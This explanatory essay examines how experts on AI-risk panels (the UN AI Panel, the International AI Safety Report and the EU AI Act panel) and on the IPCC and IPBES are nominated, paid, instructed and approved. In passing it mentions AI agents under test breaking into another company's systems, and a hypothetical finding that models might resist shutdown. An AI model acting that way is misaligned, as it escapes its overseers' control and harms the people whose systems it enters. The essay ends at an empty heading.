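# Personal capacity and institutional representation on scientific panels that assess AI risk

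## What does it mean to serve in a personal capacity?

Governments that want to know how dangerous a technology is often ask a scientific panel, a group of experts who review the existing research and jointly report what it supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has existed since 1988, and the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes expert committees on subjects such as vaccines and outbreaks. Artificial intelligence now has two such panels. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI Panel), a United Nations body whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

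A panel member who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions from an employer or a government and does not speak for one. A delegate represents a government or organization, which can tell the delegate what to say. Much of the confusion between the two roles comes from the word "nominee", which describes only how a person came to be considered. A scientist nominated by a government can serve as its delegate or in a personal capacity, with no obligation to that government.

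The role matters because it may affect a panel's candor, its vulnerability to capture and the uptake of its findings. Candor is the degree to which the panel's text says what its members believe the evidence shows. Capture is the systematic bending of a panel's agenda or findings toward an interest it is meant to assess. Uptake is governments' acceptance of the findings and their use of them in decisions. With AI, candor, uptake and freedom from capture are hardest to maintain when a panel assesses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. One route to such harm is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) addressed both topics in its first report, which warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes" and found that reliable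 methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has named several positions between the pure individual and the pure delegate. Its 2016 decision *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* sorts the members of its advisory groups into five types. Type A members serve in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. Type B members are also individuals, but each represents an interest that several organizations share, without speaking for any one of them. Type C members are organizations, such as companies, trade unions and universities. Type D members are the authorities of EU member states, and Type E members are other public bodies, including foreign governments and international organizations. Members of Types C, D and E send representatives,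 and those sent by Types D and E must be civil servants or public employees.

### Five questions behind one label

Even "Type A" means only that nobody outside the panel may instruct a member. It leaves open who nominates the member, who appoints, who pays and who approves the text, so a panel can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

Anyone qualified could apply to join the UN AI Panel through an open call, and over 2,600 people did. But the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, also asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, and the Assembly, whose members are all governments, appointed them. Governments therefore had a role in both the recommendation and the appointment,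 although none has a seat on the panel.

A member's time and a panel's running costs can be paid for by different sources. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership as a "non-remunerated position", so members' income comes from elsewhere. Donors cover part of the panel's own costs. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their contributions, and says it could not have done its work without them. Under the resolution, such contributions should be public.

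The members approve the text themselves. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel states in its report that it had full discretion over the content, that the text represents a "broad consensus", and that no member has to endorse every point. In the same disclaimer, it adds that nothing in the report represents the official view of any government or organization with which a member has ties. Members therefore do not have to follow their governments' positions, and governments are not committed to what the members wrote.

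IPCC authors work as independent experts, but government delegates approve the short version of each report, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line. Calling the IPCC a panel of independent experts is therefore accurate for the drafting stage but misleading for the approval stage. When a panel is described as independent, it helps to know which stage of its work the description covers.

### What a UN expert promises

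The UN has a legal status, "expert on mission", for people who carry out tasks for it without joining its staff. The status comes from the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946. Human rights rapporteurs, members of the International Law Commission and members of the UN AI Panel all have it. It gives them the immunities they need to do their work. These immunities cover their official acts, so the protection continues after the appointment ends, and only the Secretary-General can waive it.

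In return, the expert accepts certain duties. Under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002; ST/SGB/2002/9), an expert's responsibilities are "not national but exclusively international". Each expert promises in a signed declaration "not to seek or accept instructions" about the work from any government or other source outside the UN.

The rest of the regulations set out more specific rules. Experts must avoid public statements that reflect badly on their independence and impartiality, and the UN decides which statements do. They may not pass on unpublished information they learned through the position, even after they leave. They also may not accept gifts, honours or pay from a government or anyone else for their work as UN experts. An expert who helps manage or partly owns a business that could profit from the expert's UN position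 must sell the stake or step aside from the matter. The Secretary-General can ask for a financial disclosure statement, which stays confidential. The Secretary-General or the appointing body can end the appointment of an expert who breaks the rules.

The promise covers only instructions from outside the UN, although the panel's own paraphrase near the end of its report omits the words "external to the Organization". Other arrangements have to deal with instructions from inside the UN. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

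The regulations also require experts to act only in the UN's interests and to keep their personal convictions from harming those interests. They define integrity to include honesty and truthfulness. These two duties will usually be compatible, but the regulations leave some doubt about what an expert should do if an honest finding embarrassed the UN. Still, the UN seems unlikely to gain in the long run from a panel that slanted its findings in the UN's favor.

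All of these rules govern conduct, not the circumstances in which a member forms a judgment. Four of those circumstances do not change when the member signs.

An expert who serves in a personal capacity can still have an employer. The official commentary on the regulations, a guide without legal force, assumes that part-time experts have other jobs and says only that these should be compatible with the role. The UN AI Panel draws some of its members from the private sector.

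Funding can also influence a panel member who keeps the promise to take no instructions. A professor whose laboratory depends on grants from a ministry or an AI developer may know what the funder would like to read without being told.

Nationality also still matters when members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's report lists a country under each member's name, and the resolution allows no more than two members of any one nationality. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine supported the initiative but raised a potential conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, although that expert would be under the same rules as the other 39.

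The hope of staying on the panel is another incentive. The General Assembly set members' terms at three years and did not mention a second term, but it reserved the right to decide on the future of the panel's mandate at a review in its eighty-second session, in 2027. The members therefore report to governments that will soon consider whether the panel should continue. This incentive may have no effect on what members write, but a declaration does not remove it.

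The EU has tried to deal with one of these ties directly. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to support enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), those experts serve in a personal capacity. A separate paragraph bars them from working for a provider of AI systems, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. That paragraph would be redundant if serving in a personal capacity already secured independence from the companies. The ban also excludes people who are working on the most capable models inside those companies. It does not remove the hope of reappointment, since the terms are renewable and the Commission makes the appointments.

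### The American distinction

US law distinguishes more sharply than the UN does between people who serve as individuals and people who serve as representatives, and it applies different ethics rules to each group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most committees of outsiders that advise the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), a short guide for members of Congress, describes the two main ways an outsider can sit on one.

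Agencies appoint some members for their own best judgment, which they must exercise free from conflicts of interest. Legally, these members are "special government employees", a status for temporary work of up to 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. They file financial disclosure statements with the agency and negotiate a remedy if a conflict is found.

Other members sit as "representatives". A representative is not a government employee and gives the view of an outside organization or a recognizable group, such as an industry, labor unions or environmental groups. Ethics guidance expects representatives to "represent a particular bias". They file no disclosure statements under the ethics statute, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. (There is also a third category, the ex officio member, who holds a seat by virtue of a federal office.)

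Representatives have the most obvious stake but face the lightest scrutiny, because a conflict review looks for hidden partiality and representatives are appointed for their partiality. The European Commission gives a similar reason in its 2016 decision, which exempts representatives from declarations because they stand for an interest that is "openly declared". The safeguard is instead the makeup of the committee, which the US statute requires to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view so that members' declared biases offset each other.

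Much then depends on agencies using the right label. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), the current text of the federal rules, requires a committee's charter to state which designations the agency expects its members to have. Agencies have a clear incentive to label an expert a representative, because doing so avoids a conflict-of-interest review.

American representatives are not always delegates in the sense defined above. A trade association can instruct the person it sends, but environmental groups have no central body that could do so, and a member who speaks for them has to work out alone what they would want. The same is true of the EU's Type B members. Both kinds of member are meant to be partial, but nobody can instruct them, which is another reason to ask the five questions separately.

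### One scientist, two seats

Suppose a company that trains advanced AI models employs a scientist to test them for dangerous behavior, and an advisory group is about to assess the risk of loss of control. The Commission's 2016 rules are useful for this example because they provide both for members who serve in a personal capacity and for members who represent an institution.

The scientist first applies as an individual. She has to submit a declaration of interests with her application, and if she joins the group, the declaration goes on a public register. Her job does not automatically disqualify her. Officials consider the nature and size of the interest and how far it could reasonably influence her advice. If they find a conflict, they can turn her down, admit her with restrictions (she might sit out the drafting of some passages or abstain from certain votes), or offer her a Type B seat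 to represent a shared interest. If they admit her with restrictions, she must give the group her own opinion and set aside any position her employer's policy department sends her to defend.

A seat on the UN AI Panel would add duties. She could not show her employer an unpublished draft. If she held shares in the company and it stood to gain from her position, she would have to sell them or step aside from the matter. She could not sit on the EU's AI Act panel while the company employed her.

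Now suppose the company holds the seat and sends her to fill it. The company is the member and has to join the EU's public register of lobbying organizations. It can send a colleague instead when the agenda changes, although the Commission may refuse anyone it considers inappropriate. She files no declaration of interests, and she can take instructions from the company and report back. Her job in the meeting is to give the company's view, even if she privately believes the company underrates the danger.

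She could say in each seat that existing tests cannot rule out that a model would resist being shut down. In the first seat, she would be giving one well-informed person's opinion, which commits nobody else. Readers should allow for the possible influence of her salary, and her declaration gives them some idea of how much. In the second seat, she would be speaking for the company, and the statement would be striking because the company has a commercial reason not to make it.

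If she says instead that the tests are adequate, the order reverses. Readers would expect the company's representative to say so whether or not it were true, so the statement should change their minds very little. It should count for more coming from her as an individual, provided that she really is speaking for herself. A declaration of interests can show that she has an employer, but not whether she cleared her remarks with that employer beforehand. If she did, readers will give a company's position the weight they meant for a scientist's opinion.

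## How are the panels that assess AI risk set up?

Three international bodies now assess the risks of advanced AI: the UN AI Panel, the International AI Safety Report and the scientific panel that the European Commission set up under the EU's AI Act. In all three, experts write the assessments as individuals, but governments or regulators are involved at different stages. UN member states appoint the UN panel's members but have no say over its text. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate people to comment on a draft, and the chair decides what to do with the comments. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, picks the experts on its panel and then decides whether to act on their warnings.

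### How the UN panel got its shape

The idea for the UN panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. According to the United Nations, the group advised him on policy and finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. According to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), both proposals went into the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led an "arduous" negotiation over the details. The new panel's job is narrower than the advisory body's because it assesses research and may not tell governments which policies to adopt.

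The early drafts gave governments a larger role than the final text did. In March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, Costa Rica and Spain proposed a two-part panel. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 people, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40. The next draft, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* dates to 15 May, had a single panel of 40 and a separate committee of 20 to appoint it. The Secretary-General would choose half of that committee, and a "Plenary on AI" would elect the other half from member states' nominees.

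By June, the draft no longer included the appointment committee or the plenary. Under the UN General Assembly's second revised draft, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people, and the Assembly would appoint them. Every later version kept this procedure, and the remaining changes concerned whom the Secretary-General could recommend.

The June draft asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states and from others, and only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. In the third revision, dated 24 June, the UN General Assembly's negotiators made disclosure compulsory, excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. In the fourth revision, dated 17 July, they dropped the reference to state nominations and the nationality limit, and instead allowed no more than two members from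 the same affiliation.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, hoped that this would be the final draft. Their covering letter placed it under a silence procedure, so it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. But the resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August brought back state nominations and the nationality limit, and kept the limit on affiliations. It did not bring back the "other nominations" that the June drafts had mentioned alongside those of states, so the Secretary-General has to give special consideration only to nominations from governments.

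Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, helps to explain these changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Those countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance. The richer states "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel.

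This account comes from one side of the negotiations, and the drafts do not show which government asked for what, but they are fairly consistent with it. Later drafts left out the elected plenary, which would have been the kind of link that the developing countries wanted, but kept state nominations, a smaller version of the same demand. Such a plenary would not have been unusual. At the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides the rules of procedure, including how the panel prepares and approves its reports.

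The UN AI Panel has no such plenary, and the resolution contains no rules of procedure. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on a full set of principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's leaders, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, were therefore left to write the rules. This gives the experts unusual freedom, but it also means that outsiders know how the panel makes decisions only if the panel tells them.

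A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report did not explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority positions. (Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, had served on the advisory body that proposed the panel.) The members approve the text, but readers cannot tell how many of them must object before a sentence is removed.

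Governments on both sides of the argument were also wary of the UN. According to Oweke, UN agencies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for a shrinking pool of donor money, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Member states therefore wanted the UN to give the panel administrative and logistical help but stay out of its substantive work. They also did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In the resolution, they asked the Secretary-General to draw on capacities from across the UN, including an inter-agency working group on AI.

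The digital office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway. The resolution had neither named nor excluded it. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, also supply staff. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release about its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel" in the secretariat's role. This goes beyond the logistical help that governments had in mind, although the panel has to request it. The panel's 40 members have other jobs and meet mostly online, so they may well ask for a lot. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the digital office has its own policy mandate.

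### Who got the 40 seats

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew about 65 applicants for every seat, from more than 140 countries. Guterres announced his nominees on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed all of them. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information center in Washington, their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The Assembly therefore did not replace any of the Secretary-General's choices, but governments may still have influenced the membership. A Secretary-General who needs the Assembly's approval has a reason to avoid candidates whom many governments would reject, and readers cannot tell from the published list whether any applicant was passed over for this reason.

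The resolution allows the panel at most two members of the same nationality and two with the same affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have each reached the nationality limit. But nationality is a poor guide to where members work. According to the biographies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page, six members from other countries have posts at universities in the United States, including the members from Iran, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The affiliation limit is meant to stop one institution from dominating. Princeton and ETH Zurich have reached it, with two professors each on the panel.

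UN employees cannot be members, but people with government roles can. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel published its first report, which it called preliminary, less than four months later, on 1 July. An assessment cycle takes about three years at IPBES and six or seven at the IPCC. The panel could not have taken much longer, because the resolution requires it to present a report every year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new forum for governments and others. The next Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to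 the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Governments control this calendar, but the panel's members may issue thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. They published the first in September 2026, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tucker and colleagues had asked in July whether the panel sets its own agenda, and it does so at least for briefs. Briefs are quicker to produce than annual reports but, as Oweke notes, go through less scientific scrutiny.

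The co-chairs also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the members do not have to act on those views. This is a much weaker link to governments than a plenary with power over the rules would have been.

The resolution limits the panel's work to the non-military domain, and the panel cannot change this. The wording became tighter during the negotiation. The June drafts applied the limit to the scope of the resolution, while the final version expressly applies it to the panel's own activities. This leaves a large gap in the panel's coverage of catastrophic risk, because it can assess whether people might lose control of a civilian AI agent but not of the same model inside a weapons system.

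### A report with one final editor

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 backed the idea of the International AI Safety Report, and the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The report has no founding resolution, and its rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. According to a UK government press release, these principles were inspired by the IPCC and similar bodies.

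The most important difference from the IPCC's rules, however, is that the chair has final authority over the report's scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". No government or group of governments can block a sentence.

The British government wrote the procedures for the first report, which came out in January 2025, and intended to revise them before later ones, but in July 2025 it still presented them as the rules for the series. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed much the same process. A writing team of more than 30 people produced the drafts, and outside specialists reviewed early versions. A consolidated draft then went to several groups at once, including the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees of governments and international organizations, and 24 senior advisers, among them the computer scientists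 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the procedures, the chair appoints the senior advisers. Companies and civil society organizations also commented.

Corporate interests enter this process openly at the review stage. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear in the list of reviewers as organizations. The writing team and the chair considered the reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate".

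Members of the Expert Advisory Panel have slightly stronger rights. Under the 2024 procedures, they meet at least twice while a report is being written, and the chair and secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. A government's nominee cannot veto the text.

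According to the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations have a nominee on its panel, as do the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for a total of 32 nominating bodies. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which appears several times in the report, therefore includes the organizations. There were 30 countries in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated that month. The 2026 list does not include the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies.

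It is unclear whether a comment from one of these nominees is a scientist's opinion or a government's position. The procedures call them "nominated representatives", which sounds like delegates, but do not state whether their governments may instruct them. The member list from the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes both Canada's chief science adviser, who holds a government post, and a computer science professor from the University of São Paulo. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page calls Liming Zhu, of the national research agency CSIRO, "Australia's representative". All members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

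This matters less because the government nominees did not control the text. According to the report itself, the writing team had discretion over the content, under the chair's leadership, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". The abstract is misleading on this point. It mentions more than 100 contributing experts and then gives "these independent experts" collective discretion over the content, which could be taken to include the nominees.

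The British government is more closely involved in the report than the other 28 nations are. It commissioned the report, the Crown owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other five work for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The procedures give the secretariat some influence over the report's content. It advises Bengio, the chair, on whom to recruit as writers, collates the nominees' comments, coordinates the edits that follow and suggests how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Bengio can reject its advice.

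The arrangement can change quickly, since no assembly has to approve a new scope or a new writer. The 2026 edition dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid overlapping with the UN AI Panel. But the series' future is also less secure. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat is asked only to explore options for later reports, and no edition after 2026 is guaranteed.

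### The EU's experts and their regulator

The EU panel instead exists to help enforce the law. Its members support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. It selected the experts through a public call, and governments have no right to nominate anyone.

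Nationality still affects who is appointed. Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, each EU country should have between one and three experts on the panel, provided that qualified people apply, and so should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. Nationals of these countries must together make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's current list has 60 names, the legal maximum. Eleven are nationals of other countries, including Canada, China and the United States, which is one fewer than the rule allows. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as their candidate for chair, and the Commission makes the formal appointment.

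The EU has stricter rules than the UN on its panel's independence from companies. It bars members from working for AI providers and publishes their declarations of interest. Members of the UN AI Panel also have to disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues criticized the panel for not publishing the declarations.

The panel's independence from the Commission is limited. The Commission selects the experts, can dismiss those who no longer meet the conditions, and assigns most of the tasks. The AI Office and the Commission's research service run the secretariat together. The experts adopt their rules of procedure by majority vote, but the secretariat proposes those rules and has to agree to them. Members can be paid for leading or contributing to a task that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for a warning they prepare on their own initiative.

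Such a warning is the panel's most distinctive power. The regulation calls it a "qualified alert", and it works as follows:

1. Members can start preparing an alert about a general-purpose AI model at any time, without a request from the Commission.
2. More than half of the members must vote for it. With 60 members, this means at least 31.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. It can close the matter or take steps under the AI Act, such as demanding information from the company or evaluating the model.
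4. Before it takes any of these steps, the Office informs the European AI Board, on which EU governments sit.

The experts can also seek information that is not public. If a third of the members agree, the expert in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the demand unnecessary or disproportionate, and only the few experts working on the task see the documents. This is still a considerable advantage over the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, which work from existing research, much of it produced by the companies themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by November 2026, panel members had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents involving loss of control.

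The EU gives organized interests a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its members come from industry, civil society and academia, and several EU agencies have permanent seats. A company can therefore try to influence the AI Office through the Forum without having an employee on the scientific panel. Companies can comment on the scientists' draft of the International AI Safety Report, and their employees can be members of the UN AI Panel.

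### The three bodies compared

| | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may instruct the experts? | Nobody; members serve in a personal capacity, and the secretariat does not direct their scientific work | Nobody may dictate the writers' text; the rules are silent on government nominees | Members serve in a personal capacity; the Commission assigns tasks |
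| Who nominates them? | Candidates apply; states may also nominate | The chair looks for writers with the secretariat's advice; states and organizations nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | Candidates apply; states have no right to nominate |
| Who appoints them? | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair appoints writers and senior advisers | The Commission |
| Who pays? | Members are unpaid; the UN and donors support the panel's work | Britain commissions the report and provides much of the secretariat | The Commission pays for tasks that the AI Office requests |
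| Who approves the text? | The members, by an unpublished procedure | The chair | The members; an alert needs a majority |
| Who runs the secretariat? | The UN's digital office, with other agencies | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila | The AI Office and the Commission's research service |
| Where do governments enter? | Nomination, appointment and the 2027 review | Comments on the draft | The European AI Board, before the AI Office acts on an alert |

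Several people have worked for more than one of the three bodies. Bengio has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, co-leads the UN AI Panel with Ressa and is an ordinary member of the EU panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 report. Several people who worked on that report are now on the EU panel, including Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter, and Charlotte Stix, who was in the writing group.

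Some overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, and shared members can keep the panels from repeating each other's work. But if all three panels reached the same conclusion about loss of control, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among three panels with no members in common.

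## Where do governments enter the work of the IPCC and the WHO?

The scientists who write IPCC reports do so as individual experts and do not represent their countries. In the IPCC's written procedures (2013), the panel's "members" are countries, and its sessions are meetings of government delegates. The authors are a separate group. The governments elect a Bureau, which picks new authors for each report.

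Recent events in the United States show how separate IPCC authors are from government delegates. According to the American Geophysical Union's web page *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, the State Department has nominated no experts since February 2025. The US government attended neither of that year's IPCC sessions, its first absence since the panel began in 1988, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw. The American authors would have had to leave if they had been delegates, but more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts stayed on. For the newest reports, an alliance of universities nominated experts instead, submitting more than 280 names in April 2025. It could do so because the IPCC admits universities as observer organizations, which may nominate experts.

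The American government's absence still matters. The government used to pay for authors' travel, so the universities and the AGU have had to raise money. No American delegate can object to a sentence in a summary while the government stays away. In *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the IPCC's early history, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) caution that states choose whom to nominate and need not choose mainly on merit. The American case suggests that this power is weaker where universities can nominate scientists without the government, which may not be possible everywhere.

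### From outline to acceptance

The IPCC's Special Report on Climate Change and Cities has completed most of the stages of an IPCC report, and governments are due to approve it in March 2027.

Governments decided to commission the IPCC's Cities report about nine years before the Bureau chose its authors. After such a decision, experts normally draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The Bureau selects the participants from nominations by governments, observer organizations and its own members. Government delegates then decide whether to go ahead, and they settle the scope, outline, timetable and budget. They agreed on the outline of the Cities report in Sofia in the summer of 2024.

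Governments have a good deal of power during scoping, because scientists have no findings to defend yet and the finished report has to conform to the work plan that the delegates approved. If the delegates leave a subject out of the outline, the authors will find it hard to add later. On the UN AI Panel, by contrast, the members can choose the subjects of their thematic briefs.

The next stage is nomination. Each government has a "focal point", an office that handles its IPCC business and compiles its list of experts. According to the IPCC, focal points and observer organizations submitted 1,201 nominations for the Cities report, and 97 experts got a place. For its main series, the Seventh Assessment Report, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from a pool of 3,771, about twice the selection rate. Governments therefore can't guarantee that the scientists they nominate will be appointed.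 The rules also allow the Bureau to choose people whom nobody nominated, if it knows them through their publications.

Governments still have some influence over the Bureau. They elect its members, each of whom may bring a government representative to its meetings. When the Bureau chooses authors, it must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. It must also report to the delegates on how it chose them.

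Lead authors write the chapters under coordinating lead authors, who are responsible for larger sections, and can enlist other experts to contribute material. Delegates take no part in the drafting. The first draft goes to expert reviewers, and governments receive a copy only for information. The second draft goes to experts and governments together. Anyone with relevant expertise could register to review the second draft of the Cities report, and had until 3 July 2026 to comment. Each government, however, sends one set of comments on each report, which its ministries have to agree on.

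The authors must consider these comments but do not have to follow them, and they remain responsible for the text. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that every substantive comment is properly considered. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. An author who rejects a ministry's suggestion and the ministry that made it must therefore both be ready to defend their positions in public.

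The co-chairs of the relevant working group are responsible for drafting the Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on it when they review the second draft of the full report, and they comment again in writing on the summary's final draft. Their delegates then meet to approve it. The IPCC defines approval as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". Delegates can reword, move or delete sentences, and they have cut whole passages. Once a working group has approved a summary, the full Panel cannot change it, because every government had the chance to take part in the approval.

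The chapters need only "acceptance", which means that delegates do not go through them line by line but must be satisfied that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The review is lighter because, according to the procedures, the reports are too long and technical for a meeting to rewrite. The cover of each working group's volume must state that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail.

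The IPCC handles two other kinds of document differently. The Synthesis Report, which draws together a whole cycle of assessments, has a longer part that delegates adopt section by section, roughly a page at a time. Technical Papers, which repackage material from earlier reports, don't need government approval. Governments review the draft, and the authors then finish it in consultation with the Bureau, which acts as an editorial board. A footnote can record a differing view. The International AI Safety Report treats comments from government nominees in a similar way. The IPCC can therefore publish without line-by-line approval, but it does so only for documents that contain no new assessment.

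### What authors can refuse

The authors' main protection during approval is a rule that the approved summary must match the factual content of the full report. The coordinating lead authors should be consulted to make sure that it does. The procedures do not give them a vote or an explicit veto, but if an author says that a proposed sentence contradicts the chapter, delegates who insist on it are asking the meeting to break that rule.

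The same rule offers little protection against deletion, because a summary can omit an uncomfortable finding and still be consistent with every chapter behind it. Authors are therefore in a fairly strong position to keep a false sentence out, but have little power to stop a true one from being cut. Readers need to check the chapters before concluding that the IPCC has nothing to report on a subject.

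The governments' wording can also affect the chapters. After acceptance, authors may make only grammatical and minor editorial changes and those needed for consistency with the summary. They must list the consistency changes in writing, so anyone can check whether a change corrected an error or only matched the chapter to the summary. Even so, this process adjusts the chapters to fit the summary, although the summary is supposed to follow from the evidence.

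After the IPCC publishes a report, a government that dislikes a finding cannot use the panel's error-correction procedure to reopen it. That procedure covers factual mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, and it expressly excludes differences of opinion and new evidence.

### Holding up a report without changing a word

Governments also control when the reports come out, and they have been unable to agree on a schedule for the Seventh Assessment Report. They disagree about whether all three main volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end in 2028. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, reported that the impasse had lasted nearly three years.

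Some governments want the volumes to inform that review. Others argue that this would compress the schedule too much and make the science follow a political calendar. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained when the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was suspended. The last volume would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest.

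The dispute then spread to the budget. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), delegates agreed on 4 December to fund the IPCC's work in 2027, less than a month before the year began. They put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on the physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

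The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates at a session in March 2026 had no mandate to negotiate the timetable. A scientist who serves in a personal capacity does not need a mandate. The authors have been working on reports without a firm publication date, although nobody has changed their drafts. The General Assembly has less opportunity to leave the UN AI Panel's reports without a date, since the founding resolution requires one every year, but it could change that arrangement at its 2027 review.

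IPBES, the biodiversity panel, closely resembles the IPCC. Its members are also states, outside experts write its assessments, and its plenary approves each summary line by line and accepts the chapters. Unlike the IPCC, it has a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel choose the authors. Governments elect this panel's 25 members, five from each of the UN's five regions, for their personal expertise. Governments also have more control over nominations than at the IPCC, because no more than about a fifth of the authors may be nominees of other organizations. A university alliance like the American one would probably find it harder to make up for an absent government at IPBES.

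### Why governments replaced a panel of six

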